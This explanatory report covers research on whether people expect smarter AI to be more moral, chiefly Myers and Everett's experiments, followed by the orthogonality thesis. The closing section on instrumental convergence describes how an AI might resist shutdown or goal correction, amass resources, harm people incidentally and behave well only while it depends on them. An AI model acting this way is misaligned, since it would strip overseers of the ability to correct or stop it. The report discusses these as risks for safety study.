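# Do people expect smarter AI to be more moral?

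## What the question means and how it can be measured

Many people who think about the future of AI expect AI systems to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have long argued over whether that expectation is correct, but psychologists have only recently begun to measure how common it is. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) is the largest effort so far, with nine experiments and nearly 4,000 participants, most of them British. This section covers how to measure whether people hold the belief, not whether it is true.

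The answer matters for safety work, which is the training, testing and monitoring developers use to try to keep a system from causing harm. Someone who thinks a smarter AI is automatically kinder has less reason to ask companies to pay for this work or governments to require it. Myers and Everett add that the belief could undermine itself. They think today's more capable systems behave acceptably largely because developers invested in making them do so, and that the public could demand less of this investment if it believes intelligence alone makes AI behave well. This is a conjecture, since the experiments measured how moral, trustworthy and dangerous participants thought an AI would be, but not how much safety work they would support.

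### Level, change and cause

The phrase "smart AI is moral" can express at least three beliefs. The first is that intelligent AI systems are generally moral. The second is that a more intelligent AI is more moral than a less intelligent one, regardless of how moral either one is. The third is that intelligence itself makes an AI more moral.

People can expect smarter AI to be more moral than today's AI without expecting it to be moral overall. Suppose a woman rates the morality of today's AI at 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that of a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any human, at 3. She expects the smarter AI to be more moral, but she doubts the morality of both, since she rates them below the middle of the scale. Suppose her neighbour rates both at 6. He thinks well of AI's morality but does not expect added intelligence to improve it.

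Her two numbers don't show why she expects the more intelligent machine to be more moral. She may think a superintelligent machine would work out what is right and act on it. Or she may think that by the time anyone builds one, companies will have spent many years on safety and legislators will have caught up, so the extra point has nothing to do with intelligence. Her reason matters a lot for policy, because she may conclude that safety work is unnecessary if she credits the intelligence, but has every reason to keep demanding that work if she thinks it made the difference.

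Opinion polls about trust in AI measure how much people trust it now, so a low score is not evidence against a belief that AI would become more moral as it became more intelligent. To detect that belief, which this report calls the intelligence-to-morality inference, researchers need to see people rate an agent as more moral after learning only that it is more intelligent.

### What the main terms mean

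This research uses "intelligence" in a broad and a narrow sense. In some experiments, Myers and Everett described it to participants broadly, as the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. In others, they asked participants to think only of how effectively an agent achieves its goals, whatever those goals are. Philosophers call this narrower ability instrumental rationality, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Gifted swindlers and gifted surgeons both have it. The choice of definition affects what a result can mean. Understanding the world arguably includes understanding what other people consider right and wrong, so the broad definition almost implies some link between intelligence and morality.

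Myers and Everett gave their participants a general definition of morality that combined making good moral decisions with caring about others and avoiding harm to them. Their later experiments separated moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence is knowing moral norms, predicting which outcomes are good or bad, and explaining why an act is right or wrong. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They illustrate the distinction with a person and a dog. Understanding that a kick would hurt the dog and that most people would condemn it takes competence, while wanting to spare the dog is a matter of motivation, and a person can have the first without the second.

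Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. It overlaps with morality but is not the same, because much depends on whose intentions the system follows. A system that helps its owner cheat customers matches the owner's intentions but treats the customers badly. Moral competence alone does not guarantee alignment or morality, because a system could predict human moral judgements very accurately and still give them no weight when it acts.

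Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Intelligence alone therefore does not guarantee good values. Because the thesis is about which combinations are possible, a person can accept it and still expect the smarter systems that companies actually build to behave better than their predecessors. The thesis conflicts much more directly with the belief that greater intelligence causes AI to be more moral, at least when someone thinks this happens automatically.

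### Competence and warmth

Social psychologists had a framework for this kind of judgement before anyone applied it to machines. When people meet a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger means them harm and whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call these two dimensions warmth and competence. Warmth covers traits that reveal intent, such as friendliness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, while competence covers traits that reveal ability, such as intelligence, skill and creativity. More recent research, which Myers and Everett review, separates morality from sociability within the warmth dimension, because a person may have one without the other.

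Psychologists usually treat intelligence and morality as separable dimensions, so someone who infers good character from high intelligence is using one dimension to judge the other.

There is reasonable evidence that people judge AI systems by their warmth and competence. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. In one, 99 people were asked to write freely about their general impressions of systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the voice assistant Siri and the Netflix film recommender. A software word count found that about 9 per cent of what they wrote related to warmth and about 11 per cent to competence. In a later study, 154 people rated 15 systems on 5-point scales and on average gave higher ratings for competence than for warmth.

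Game-playing systems scored 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth, while virtual assistants scored 3.68 and 3.11. Because the competence scores were almost the same, the difference in warmth suggests that people don't derive warmth from competence alone. Perceived warmth appears to depend heavily on how closely the system's interests seem to match people's. McKee and colleagues tested this with descriptions of a fictitious system called Rho. Participants who read that Rho's reward came from helping people saw its interests as slightly closer to human interests, and the closer those interests seemed, the warmer they judged it to be. Reading that Rho could act without prompting made participants see it as more autonomous, and those who saw it as more autonomous tended to rate it as more competent.

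This evidence only partly answers the question. McKee and colleagues varied a system's goals and independence but not its intelligence, so they did not test whether people would rate a more intelligent system as warmer. Their rating studies also measured warmth with the words "warm" and "well-intentioned", which are close to moral motivation but do not cover fairness or a concern to avoid harm.

Earlier research left large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, to later studies. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated the models about as warm as other humans and considerably more competent. *The silicon service spectrum* (2024), a study of chatbots, found that people saw the most warmth in models of moderate competence and less in models at either extreme. Neither result isolates the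 effect of intelligence, because real chatbots also differ in many other ways, such as tone.

### Comparing groups and augmenting one agent

An experiment can isolate that effect by changing one thing and holding the rest constant. Myers and Everett did this in more than one way, and they pre-registered all nine experiments, recording their plans in advance.

In a comparison between groups, each participant sees only one version of the agent. Some read that experts rate an AI called OmegaAI as extremely high in intelligence, others read that experts rate it as very low, and everyone then rates its morality. Participants are assigned to a version at random, so a difference between the group averages that is too large to be due to chance must come from the descriptions. Because participants never see the other version, they cannot easily guess what the researchers are comparing. The weakness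 is that participants may assume things the description doesn't say. Someone who reads that OmegaAI is extremely intelligent may picture a wealthy and careful laboratory behind it, and rate the laboratory as much as the AI.

An augmentation design tests more directly whether people believe that increasing a trait such as intelligence makes an agent more moral. The same person rates an agent, reads that one of its traits has sharply increased, and rates it again. In Myers and Everett's experiments, a breakthrough in machine learning transformed OmegaAI, while a human character called Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent. Because the agent's history and makers stay the same, a higher second rating is harder to attribute to anything other than the increase.

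When the same participants answer every version of a question, they can see exactly what has changed and may give the answer they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (2019), a meta-analysis of research on risky choices, notes that such effects tend to magnify differences. One remedy is to run the same study with separate groups as well. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026) asked parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription if 20 per cent, or 80 per cent, of others had adopted AI. The gap was about 11 dollars when each parent answered for both figures, and about 8 dollars when separate groups answered for one figure each.

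Myers and Everett also used a more explicit version of the augmentation design. Participants used a slider to rate how much the breakthrough itself had changed each trait, from -50 (drastic reduction) to +50 (drastic increase). This is the most direct measure of perceived cause in their paper, and also the one that makes the study's purpose most obvious to participants.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the ratings use a 7-point scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The steps have no fixed size, and people may interpret them differently. One participant may take a 4 to mean "as moral as an average person", while another takes it to mean "as moral as an average AI". Comparing two ratings of an AI is therefore safer than comparing an AI's rating with a human's. Averages also don't show how many people changed their ratings. A one-point rise could mean that everyone moved by one point,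 or that a quarter of the participants moved by four and the rest didn't move.

Cohen's d expresses the size of a difference in a form that readers can compare across scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings, which researchers measure with the standard deviation:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one group averages 4, another averages 3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.67. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these thresholds are arbitrary and that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter greatly even at a d of 0.1.

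A d from before-and-after ratings may not be directly comparable with a d from two separate groups, because researchers often divide by the standard deviation of the changes instead of that of the ratings. People who start high tend to finish high, so the changes usually vary less than the ratings, and d is larger for the same average change. Suppose again that ratings rise by one point and have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. The changes then have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 0.95, and d becomes 1.05. Myers and Everett's augmentation results use this kind of d. Their published values match a shortcut given by Lakens, d = t/√n, where t is the test statistic and n is the number of participants. For example, 13.96 divided by the square root of 170 gives 1.07.

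The size of a difference is distinct from the strength of the evidence for it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses. *A Tutorial on Conducting and Interpreting a Bayesian Independent T‐Test* (2025) explains that a value of 20 means the data are 20 times more likely if there is an effect than if there is none. A value of 1 supports neither hypothesis. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II* offers approximate labels: anecdotal evidence from 1 to 3, moderate from 3 to 10, strong from 10 to 30, very strong from 30 to 100, and extreme above 100. With enough participants, even a small difference can produce a very large Bayes factor.

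The p-value and the Bayes factor can lead to different conclusions. In one experiment, Myers and Everett found that participants rated an AI as slightly less dangerous after its intelligence had increased (d = -0.17, p = .026). This result is statistically significant by the conventional test, but the Bayes factor was 0.98, which means the data were about as likely if perceived danger had not changed as if it had. Myers and Everett therefore describe the evidence as weak.

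## Evidence that people infer morality from intelligence in AI

Myers and Everett asked participants for one overall rating of an AI's morality in six of their nine experiments. Participants rated the more intelligent AI as more moral in all six experiments, by about a quarter of a point to just over one point on the 7-point scale. On average, participants in each of the six still considered the more intelligent AI less moral than an ordinary person. The other three experiments measured moral competence and moral motivation separately.

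### Who took part, and when

Myers and Everett recruited 4,500 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of them earned 75 pence. Myers and Everett then removed everyone who failed an attention check, a question meant to catch people who are not reading carefully. The share removed ranged from 6.5 per cent of participants in Pilot B to 18 per cent in Study 1a. They give the remaining total as 3,895, although their figures for the individual experiments add up to 3,913, a difference too small to matter.

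About 1,400 of these people supplied the ratings most relevant here, those of a less intelligent and a more intelligent AI. The others read about a human or an AI whose morality had changed, or took part in the other three experiments. Paid volunteers are not a random sample of the public, and men outnumbered women by 231 to 126 in Pilot C, so the averages may not hold for Britain as a whole. This affects the comparisons less, because each person was randomly assigned a description to read.

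The article appeared in June 2026, but the team collected the ratings online in 2023, according to the public deposit of the data, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026). ChatGPT had come out only in late 2022, so participants who read about an AI "like ChatGPT" were thinking of a much weaker system than the ones people use now.

It is also unclear whether Study 1a was pre-registered. Myers and Everett say in the article that all nine experiments were, but in the supplement they make an exception of Study 1a, yet link to a registration for it. This matters little, because Study 1b used similar descriptions and produced a similar result.

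### Predictions and a vaccine

Although they were called pilots, Pilots A to D were full experiments with 400 recruits each. In Pilot A, participants read what experts supposedly predict about AI in general. One group read that AI will probably become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and sooner than people think. The other read that AI will not become smart in the way humans are, except perhaps in a thousand years. Both texts used chatbots such as ChatGPT as an example, but the optimistic text described their answers as an unprecedented breakthrough and the pessimistic text described them as words repeated without understanding.

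Participants then rated how moral AI would be in the near future, which the question defined as how far it would support the ethical values and behaviours that humans agree are important. This is close to asking about alignment. The optimistic group gave an average rating of 3.20 and the pessimistic group 2.57. The pessimistic text's claim that AI understands nothing may explain part of the gap. Someone who accepts that claim has good reason to doubt that AI could support any values, whether or not they think greater intelligence makes AI more moral.

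In Pilot B, the developers of OmegaAI claimed it could help design vaccines. Independent experts tested it on a disease for which scientists already had an unpublished candidate vaccine. In the high-intelligence version, OmegaAI proposed a very similar vaccine within minutes, with changes that might make it cheaper and simpler to produce. In the low-intelligence version, it strung together scientific words that made almost no biological sense and named proteins that do not exist. Participants given the high-intelligence version rated OmegaAI's morality at 3.65, while those given the low-intelligence version rated it at 2.72.

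This is weak evidence that people infer morality from intelligence, because OmegaAI showed its intelligence by doing something good. Participants may have rated it higher because a vaccine saves lives rather than because they connect intelligence with morality. An AI that designed a new nerve agent just as quickly would have shown as much intelligence, but participants probably would not have rated it as highly. Some participants may also have taken the invented proteins in the low-intelligence version for dishonesty. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the vaccine story may confound intelligence with beneficial outcomes, and they described intelligence in general terms in all the later experiments.

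### The same AI before and after a breakthrough

Pilots C and D used the augmentation design. In Pilot C, participants first rated an OmegaAI comparable to current models like ChatGPT. They then read that a breakthrough in machine learning had made it "astoundingly better" at acquiring knowledge and solving problems, so that it was rapidly becoming superintelligent. When they rated it again, its average morality rating rose from 3.22 to 3.46. The Bayes factor of 6.7 is moderate evidence and by far the lowest of the six.

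Pilot D used a story closer to the systems that AI safety researchers worry about. OmegaAI began as a first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle a wide range of tasks by itself. At this stage it was no better than existing models and sometimes worse. After the breakthrough, its morality rating rose from 2.68 to 3.12. However, the second text also renamed the system OmegaAGI and described it as a real autonomous agent that could take on many different tasks, so the result can't separate the effect of greater intelligence from that of greater independence.

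Studies 1a and 1b removed most of these complications. Study 1a compared participants who read that experts rated OmegaAI's intelligence as extremely high with those who read that experts rated it as very low. Participants were asked to suppose that the rating was entirely correct, and the text mentioned no vaccine or other achievement. The question was also simpler than in the pilots, since participants rated how moral OmegaAI was without being given an explanation of the word. On average, they rated the highly intelligent version 3.49 and the other version 2.55.

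Study 1b first described OmegaAI as having very low intelligence, then described a breakthrough that made it drastically more intelligent. OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54. This 1.11-point rise is only slightly larger than the 0.94-point gap between the separate groups in Study 1a, so demand effects can't explain most of the rise.

The table gives the average ratings for the less intelligent AI, then the more intelligent one. The last column shows whether participants thought the more intelligent AI was more or less moral than a human (an "average person" in Studies 1a and 1b), on a scale from -3 (much less) to 3 (much more).

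| Experiment | What participants read about | Intelligence (1 to 7) | Morality (1 to 7) | Cohen's d | Morality compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | AI in general: pessimistic or optimistic prediction | 4.21, 6.13 | 2.57, 3.20 | 0.48 | -1.16 |
| Pilot B | OmegaAI fails or succeeds at vaccine design | 3.60, 5.42 | 2.72, 3.65 | 0.63 | -0.76 |
| Pilot C | OmegaAI like ChatGPT, then after a breakthrough | 4.92, 5.87 | 3.22, 3.46 | 0.22 | -0.77 |
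| Pilot D | OmegaAI as a first step to AGI, then after a breakthrough | 2.93, 5.18 | 2.68, 3.12 | 0.38 | -1.11 |
| Study 1a | OmegaAI with very low or extremely high intelligence | 2.25, 6.24 | 2.55, 3.49 | 0.76 | -0.76 |
| Study 1b | OmegaAI with very low intelligence, then after a breakthrough | 2.35, 5.77 | 2.43, 3.54 | 0.78 | -0.54 |

People who think an AI is more intelligent also tend to think it is more moral, though not in every study. Among people who had read the same text about OmegaAI in Pilot B, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.23 in the low-intelligence group and 0.47 in the high-intelligence group. Pilots A, C and D show similar links, but in Study 1b there was almost no correlation (0.09) for the AI before the breakthrough. These correlations are weaker evidence than the experimental comparisons, because people who like AI, or who favour the upper end of a scale,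 will give higher ratings for both traits.

### Why the starting point matters

The effect is smallest in Pilot C (d = 0.22), where OmegaAI starts out like ChatGPT, and largest in Study 1b (d = 0.78), where it starts with very low intelligence. These values are comparable because both experiments used before-and-after ratings. Dividing by the spread of the ratings instead of the spread of the changes gives a similar contrast (0.17 and 0.78).

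The two experiments differed mostly in how participants rated the AI before its breakthrough. They gave the ChatGPT-like system a morality rating of 3.22 and the very unintelligent one 2.43. After the breakthrough, they rated OmegaAI almost the same in both experiments, 3.46 in Pilot C and 3.54 in Study 1b. Across all six experiments, the more intelligent AI scored between 3.12 and 3.65, regardless of the comparison. Participants seem to have had a fairly stable view of how moral a highly intelligent AI would be, and the size of the effect depended largely on how unintelligent the other AI was.

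Participants in Pilot C also perceived a smaller increase in intelligence. They rated the ChatGPT-like system's intelligence at 4.92 out of 7, and the breakthrough raised this rating by less than a point, compared with more than three points in Study 1b. They may have doubted that the breakthrough achieved much, or a scale that ends at 7 may have left them too little room to report a larger increase.

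Dividing the difference in morality by the difference in perceived intelligence roughly adjusts for how much perceived intelligence varied in each study. In Pilot C, morality ratings rose by about 0.25 points for each extra point of perceived intelligence. The figure was 0.33 in Pilot A, 0.20 in Pilot D, 0.24 in Study 1a and 0.32 in Study 1b. This suggests that people draw much the same inference from a ChatGPT-like system as from the others. The figure was higher in Pilot B, at 0.51, as one would expect if participants were also giving OmegaAI credit for the vaccine.

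Pilot C is the most relevant of the six to public debate about AI, because people who hear about a coming breakthrough compare it with the systems they already use, not with a machine that fails every test. The best available estimate for that comparison is a rise of about a quarter of a point. The larger effect in Study 1b may partly reflect the belief that a machine needs some ability to reason before it can be called moral. Someone could believe this without believing that intelligence beyond that basic level makes an AI more moral.

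The other half of Pilot C's participants read that the breakthrough had increased OmegaAI's morality, and their morality ratings rose by 1.90 points, from 3.18 to 5.08. Telling participants that intelligence had increased therefore raised morality ratings about an eighth as much as telling them that morality had increased. In Pilot D, it raised them a fifth as much.

### More moral than other AI, but less moral than people

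Even the most intelligent versions of the AI scored below the midpoint of the morality scale in all six experiments. Whenever participants compared the AI directly with a human, they rated the highly intelligent version as less moral, with average ratings from -1.16 in Pilot A to -0.54 in Study 1b. The same participants rated it as more intelligent than a human, by 0.45 to 1.78 points on the equivalent intelligence scale.

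*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) found similar doubts. Participants rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence, and the 286 answers averaged 2.62, somewhat below the scale's midpoint of 3. They were also fairly unwilling to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice, with an average of 2.38.

Participants disagreed considerably around these averages. In Study 1b, ratings of the AI's morality compared with an average person's had a mean of -0.54 and a standard deviation of 1.61 after the breakthrough. Because the scale stops at -3, the ratings could vary that much only if some participants placed the AI above the average person. Myers and Everett do not report how many did. That number matters because people who think a superintelligent AI would be morally better than humans are the most likely to conclude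 that it needs no supervision. People who still doubt its morality have reason to want safeguards, even if they expect intelligence to make the AI more moral.

### From morality to intelligence

Myers and Everett also tested whether people infer intelligence from morality. In four of the experiments, some participants read about a less moral and a more moral AI and rated the intelligence of each. The table gives their average ratings in the same order.

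| Experiment | Intelligence (1 to 7) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot C | 4.90, 5.02 | 0.12 |
| Pilot D | 2.84, 4.42 | 1.02 |
| Study 1a | 4.69, 5.30 | 0.43 |
| Study 1b | 4.26, 5.25 | 0.67 |

The more moral AI seemed more intelligent in three of the four studies. The exception, Pilot C, gave mixed evidence. Its Bayes factor was 0.32, which favours no change in perceived intelligence by about three to one. But when the same participants compared OmegaAI's intelligence with a human's, their ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.67 on the scale from -3 to 3.

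Wording probably explains much of the gap between Pilots C and D. In Pilot C, the breakthrough made OmegaAI better at making good decisions, caring about human welfare and avoiding harm. In Pilot D, it improved the system's "ethical or moral understanding", including its ability to consider moral problems and recognise which actions would avoid harm. Understanding and recognising are intellectual abilities. The Pilot D text also described how OmegaAI had previously struggled with basic questions, and then what it could do "now", so a reader could reasonably conclude that the system had become more capable in general. The large effect in Pilot D therefore provides little evidence about whether people infer intelligence from good character.

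Myers and Everett conclude that raising an agent's morality affects its perceived intelligence more than raising its intelligence affects its perceived morality. For AI, only Pilot D supports this on the main 7-point scales. In Study 1b, extra intelligence raised the AI's morality rating by 1.11 points and extra morality raised its intelligence rating by 0.99, so the two effects were nearly equal. The overall difference Myers and Everett report for that study comes from participants who read about a human.

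The inference is also harder to interpret when people make it in both directions. A belief that intelligence makes an AI moral does not directly explain why people would think an AI with better morals had become more intelligent. They might be reasoning backwards from morality to its supposed cause, or showing a halo effect, in which one good trait makes an agent seem better all round.

### Familiarity with AI

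In five of the six experiments by Myers and Everett, how much participants thought they knew about AI made no significant difference to how much intelligence affected their morality ratings. Participants rated their knowledge of AI, how it works and how people use it on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who claimed to know more did not rate AI as more moral overall in any of the six experiments.

The only partial exception was Pilot C, where participants who considered themselves more familiar with AI raised their morality ratings less after the breakthrough. But this happened whether the breakthrough had increased OmegaAI's intelligence or its morality, so it looks like general scepticism about breakthroughs rather than a more critical view of intelligence.

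People often misjudge their own knowledge, so Study 1b added a short factual quiz from the American pollster Pew Research Center. One question asked which of several customer service features uses AI (the correct answer was a chatbot). Quiz scores had no significant effect on the morality ratings either.

These results don't rule out an effect of expertise. People can recognize a chatbot without knowing how developers shape an AI's goals, which is the knowledge most likely to weaken the inference. The quiz was also too easy to separate experts from everyone else. In one of the later experiments, most participants answered every question correctly. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, in Pilot B, each extra point of familiarity went with a 0.17-point increase in the effect of intelligence on morality, with a standard error of 0.11. The data are compatible with no influence, but also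 with a noticeably stronger inference among people who think they know AI well. An experiment comparing the public with AI researchers would be more informative than any of these analyses.

### Other experiments

No independent team appears to have published a replication of these experiments, but the article came out only four months ago. The main evidence therefore comes from one research group, one country and one recruitment website. No other published experiment seems to have varied an AI's general intelligence and measured how moral people thought the AI itself was. Myers and Everett cite research by Laakasuo and colleagues on whether a machine's competence affects how people judge its moral decisions, but that research concerns particular actions, not the machine's character.

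The closest independent experiment used a robot. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021), Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues showed 155 people a video of about a minute in which a robot guessed which of three shells hid an object. Some saw it guess correctly three times out of four, and others only once. Participants then rated how well the words trustworthy, good, truthful, unbiased and honest described the robot. On a 5-point scale, the successful robot averaged 3.23 and the unsuccessful one 2.70. The difference divided by the spread of the ratings (d) is about 0.65, within the range Myers and Everett found.

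The robot that was better at finding a hidden object scored higher on a scale that included moral words such as "good" and "honest", but this can't show that people thought it had better intentions. Participants may have taken some of the words to refer to accuracy. A robot that points to the wrong shell three times out of four has, in a sense, not been truthful, and nobody should trust its next guess. The researchers also left "well-intentioned", the item closest to moral motivation, out of the scale to keep trustworthiness separate from warmth.

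Another experiment suggests that the inference might weaken when people can see what an AI is trying to do. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), people played a coin-collecting game with AI agents. When a player took a coin of the other's colour, they gained one point and the other player lost two. The researchers trained some agents to pursue only their own score and others to consider their partner's as well. They also created clumsy versions by overriding about half of an agent's moves.

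In the first of their three studies, 101 people played with all four kinds of agent for money. They saw the considerate agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents that played without interference as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both kinds of considerate agent to both kinds of selfish agent. Of the two selfish kinds, they preferred the clumsy one, which makes sense because a skilful selfish agent is better at taking coins that cost its partner money.

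The result does not contradict Myers and Everett, because the players were choosing a partner, not rating an agent's morality. But it does draw attention to the agent's goals. In Myers and Everett's study, participants who read about OmegaAI's intelligence learned almost nothing about its goals and had to infer them. The study did not test whether people would still rate a more intelligent AI as more moral after reading that it pursued its own interests at other people's expense.

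## The argument that intelligence and values are independent

Participants in Myers and Everett's experiments read that an AI had become more intelligent and inferred that it was also somewhat more moral. The orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence alone does not support this inference. Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and his Oxford colleague Armstrong defended it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). When he posted the paper online, Armstrong explained that he was arguing against the instinctive feeling that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would consider the paper a success if people who felt this way began to give reasons for it.

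### What the thesis claims

Bostrom writes that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final ...". "In principle" means only that such combinations are logically possible. Giving a superintelligent system a particular goal, including one that respects human beings, may still be very hard in practice. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

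Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and narrows it. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent. An agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was, for example, could hardly act intelligently. He argues that a highly intelligent agent can exist with any other goal.

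Armstrong accepts that his arguments do not prove that people could build such an agent, although he thinks they make it more likely. For the systems people could build, he argues only that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

### Why intelligence would not supply goals

The argument depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as instrumental rationality, which Armstrong also calls "efficiency". An agent with this ability predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action that best serves its goal. The method is the same for every goal. For example, a route planner can find the fastest way to a hospital or to a house its user plans to burgle, and a better map improves both routes.

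An agent can be intelligent in this sense and have very strange preferences. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires.

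The narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend, but some people who seem to oppose the thesis are talking about something else. A person who expects intelligence to bring better values may be thinking of wisdom or good judgement, which the thesis does not cover.

One objection is that a very intelligent AI would learn what is right and then do it. Two ideas from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume count against this. One is the gap between "is" and "ought", which Myers and Everett cite. Facts about how the world is cannot, by themselves, imply how it ought to be. Suppose an AI knows that a planned factory will poison a river and make 400 people ill. To conclude that nobody should build the factory, it also needs the premise that people's health matters, and more facts about rivers will not supply that premise.

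Bostrom uses Hume's view of motivation instead. On this view, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Even if the AI believed that building the factory was wrong, it would not act on that belief unless it also wanted to prevent wrongdoing.

Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on Hume's view of motivation, which some philosophers reject. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be excellent at planning without forming those beliefs, or be so unlike a human that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire. Moral realists who think that moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it can still accept the thesis if they accept that an agent can be excellent at planning without moral knowledge.

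### Paperclips, chess and oracles

Bostrom illustrates the thesis with an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The goal could equally be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. Greater intelligence would help the paperclip maximiser find metal and design factories. It would not lead the AI to adopt a worthier goal, because the AI would judge that plan, like any other, by how many paperclips resulted. In the terms used earlier, the AI could have moral competence, understanding human ethics well enough to predict which of its actions would horrify people, and still lack moral motivation.

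Armstrong makes the same point by quoting an online commentator's question: how good at chess would a chess computer have to be before it started feeding the hungry? The question sounds absurd because getting better at chess means only winning more games. But it proves less about general AI than it seems to, because a chess program has no information about hunger, whereas a general AI would have information about both hunger and how to relieve it.

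Armstrong's other arguments do cover general systems. One uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward its designers specify. No computer could run AIXI, but the description works equally well for any reward, so it doesn't favour good goals. Another argument is that if engineers could build an AI with human-level intelligence, they could probably give it the goals of any human who has ever lived, including saints and serial killers.

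Armstrong's argument about superintelligent AI starts with an imagined oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects it to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI lists possible actions, queries the oracle about the consequences of each, and chooses the one that produces the most paperclips. Together, the two systems amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

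A critic could reply that a superintelligent oracle would refuse to help with a harmful project. The critic would be assuming that the oracle has good values, which is the point in dispute, just as Armstrong assumes that it has no objections. But the critic has to defend the stronger claim, that intelligence always leads to good values. Some developers might have immoral goals and do everything they could to stop their AI from developing a conscience. The critic's claim is true only if every such attempt would fail, whereas one success would be enough to support the thesis.

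### Why indifference could be dangerous

Bostrom uses a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why a machine with a goal as seemingly harmless as making paperclips could be dangerous. Some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so intelligent agents are likely to pursue them even if their final goals are very different.

Very different goals can give an AI the same reason to avoid shutdown. An AI can't make paperclips, calculate pi or cure a disease after someone switches it off. If it expects to make further progress on any of these goals, it has a reason to stay on, even if its designers gave it no desire to survive. It also has a reason to keep its goals from being changed. If engineers replaced the paperclip goal with concern for human welfare, the world would end up with fewer paperclips. This makes it risky to rely on correcting an AI's goals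 later, because a more intelligent AI would be better at preventing the correction.

Most goals are also easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power. Even an AI with a modest goal may still have reason to acquire them. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to count them repeatedly. Each count makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded, so it has no reason to stop unless counting means losing something it cares about.

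People could get in the way of any of these plans, and their bodies and surroundings contain materials an AI could use. The AI could harm people without hating them, much as a company harms frogs when it drains a marsh to build houses.

The same reasoning makes good behaviour less reassuring. An AI that wants only to calculate pi may cooperate with people while it depends on them for electricity and repairs. Bostrom argues that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect to calculate more digits without people, even though its values had not changed.

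Bostrom limits this argument to agents whose goals extend into the future, and says it is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or that faces equally powerful competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile.

### From "possible" to "likely"

Neither thesis shows that AI companies will build anything like a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong points out that particular teams will build the first advanced systems with particular goals in mind. He writes that for those teams, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

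Some people who cite the thesis seem to draw a much gloomier conclusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. Its author, whom commenters call Sasha, accuses defenders of the thesis of moving between three claims:

- Almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
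- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI will almost certainly be unfriendly.

In their papers, Bostrom and Armstrong argue mostly for the possibility, which is easy to defend. Sasha thinks many readers end up believing one of the other two claims, partly because "orthogonal" can suggest "uncorrelated". In a small forum poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. But in a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small, and their results too dependent on wording, to show how common the misreading is.

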